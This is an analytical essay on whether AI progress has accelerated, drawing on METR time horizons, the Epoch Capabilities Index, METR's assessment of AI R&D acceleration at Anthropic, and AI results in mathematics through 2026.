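Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This does not explain the recent acceleration, because the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, and their time horizons grew more slowly before that point than after it, when progress was harder.

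The time horizon also gives little information about work that can't be checked automatically. In November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

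*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 takes only about 18 months to close. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, progress on real work will not follow progress on the tests by a fixed delay.

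### A change of pace in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than METR's set of tasks. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to combine scores from many benchmarks. It rates an AI model as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and rates a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

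Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on this index, METR's time horizon and two other measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted later models. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones.

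The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not been training their models for such conditions, so the speed-up may be limited to the kinds of work they were training for. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

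In Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the index, the best ordinary models had gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models 14. On September 12, 2024, the trend line for ordinary models stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models began at 137.3. In AI Impacts' terms, this jump of 4.7 points was about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

This jump is far too small to count by AI Impacts' standard. A ten-year jump would have required about 60 points, three times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. But the standard suits slow-moving trends, such as the height of buildings. In a field that improves this fast, a company nine months ahead of its competitors has a large advantage, and the change of pace matters more than the jump. After two years, the faster trend had added 16 more points than the slower one would have, over three times the size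 of the jump.

The date and cause of the change are less certain than the change itself. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

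The essay *General capability* argues that a point on Epoch's scale has no fixed meaning, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The same objection applies to any index of this kind. If the scale were stretched at the top, steady progress would look like acceleration. This is a good reason to doubt claims of gradual acceleration, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden change of slope. Stretching a scale smoothly changes the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so if progress doubled in speed from one month to the next, it would show as a doubling on any smooth version of the scale.

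The index also shows how hard it is to apply AI Impacts' historical rates to AI. On average, its trends had one large robust jump every thousand years, and 1.4 percent of new records were such jumps. Epoch lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The chance that one of them would be a century ahead of the trend is about 0.2 percent if calculated from the rate per year and 17 percent if calculated from the rate per record. The historical search gives no basis for choosing between these rates, so a base rate for sudden jumps in AI could be off by a factor of nearly a hundred.

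### Anthropic's pace in 2026

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In AI Impacts' terms, Anthropic moved almost a year ahead of its earlier trend in one year.

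The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later gain, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose 20.4 points between February 2024 and September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It rose another 15.6 points by June 2026, when the company released Claude Fable 5. That is about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. But no Anthropic model in Epoch's data had beaten that score by the end of August, and including those months lowers the ratio to 1.3. Across all companies, the best score was slightly above the trend line in June and about two points below it by mid-August.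 The data end before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were released, so they may miss a more recent rise.

METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, without that help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Without people, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training.

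Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its future access depends on companies' goodwill. METR would also not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The acceleration would be smaller than the one that came with reasoning models if the figure were 1.3, and larger if it were 3.

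### The mathematics of 2026

AI's progress looked more like a jump in mathematics than in any other field. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and just missed a gold medal. Less than two years later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

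On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, means that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

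Famous results are too rare to form a trend, so counting them does not settle whether this was a jump. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. The second, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved 23 years later, and that gap by itself does not suggest acceleration.

The October results are more useful because the number of attempts is known. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on about 9 percent of them, or odds of roughly 1 to 10. If the odds had been rising about 26-fold a year, as they did on the original FrontierMath test in 2025, a model from October 2025 would have had odds of about 1 to 250 and made progress on 16 of the problems. A model from October 2024 would probably have made progress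 on one or none.

On these assumptions, the count goes from about 1 to 16 to 372 without any change in the rate of improvement. The first number would have looked like failure, and the second like a few lucky or easy cases. Proving a theorem is also all-or-nothing, because one false step invalidates a proof. A smooth trend that crossed a threshold can therefore explain most of what seemed sudden about 2026. The near-simultaneous proofs of VP ≠ VNP also fit this explanation, since a breakthrough at only one company would not have put its rival in the same position on the same day.

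But the trend itself had become steeper. Epoch's mathematics index was one of the three measures that rose faster with reasoning models. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the odds of solving a problem then rose far faster than they had on the original test. Threshold effects can't explain that difference, because using odds already allows for them. Changes to the test may explain a little of it. Mathematical ability probably began improving faster at least once after 2024, and reached the level of open problems while it was rising fast. A direct test would be to give the same 4,000 problems to the best models of 2024 and 2025, with as much computing time, and see whether their success falls off gradually.

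The same arithmetic applies to the tasks that models still fail. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they scored each design only as useful or not. If designing a good test takes ten sound decisions in a row, a model that makes each one correctly 60 percent of the time will produce a useful design about once in 165 attempts, and one at 90 percent about once in three. A score of zero could therefore come from models that are many years away from this kind of work or only two or three generations away. To tell which, METR would have to grade the separate decisions as well as the finished designs.
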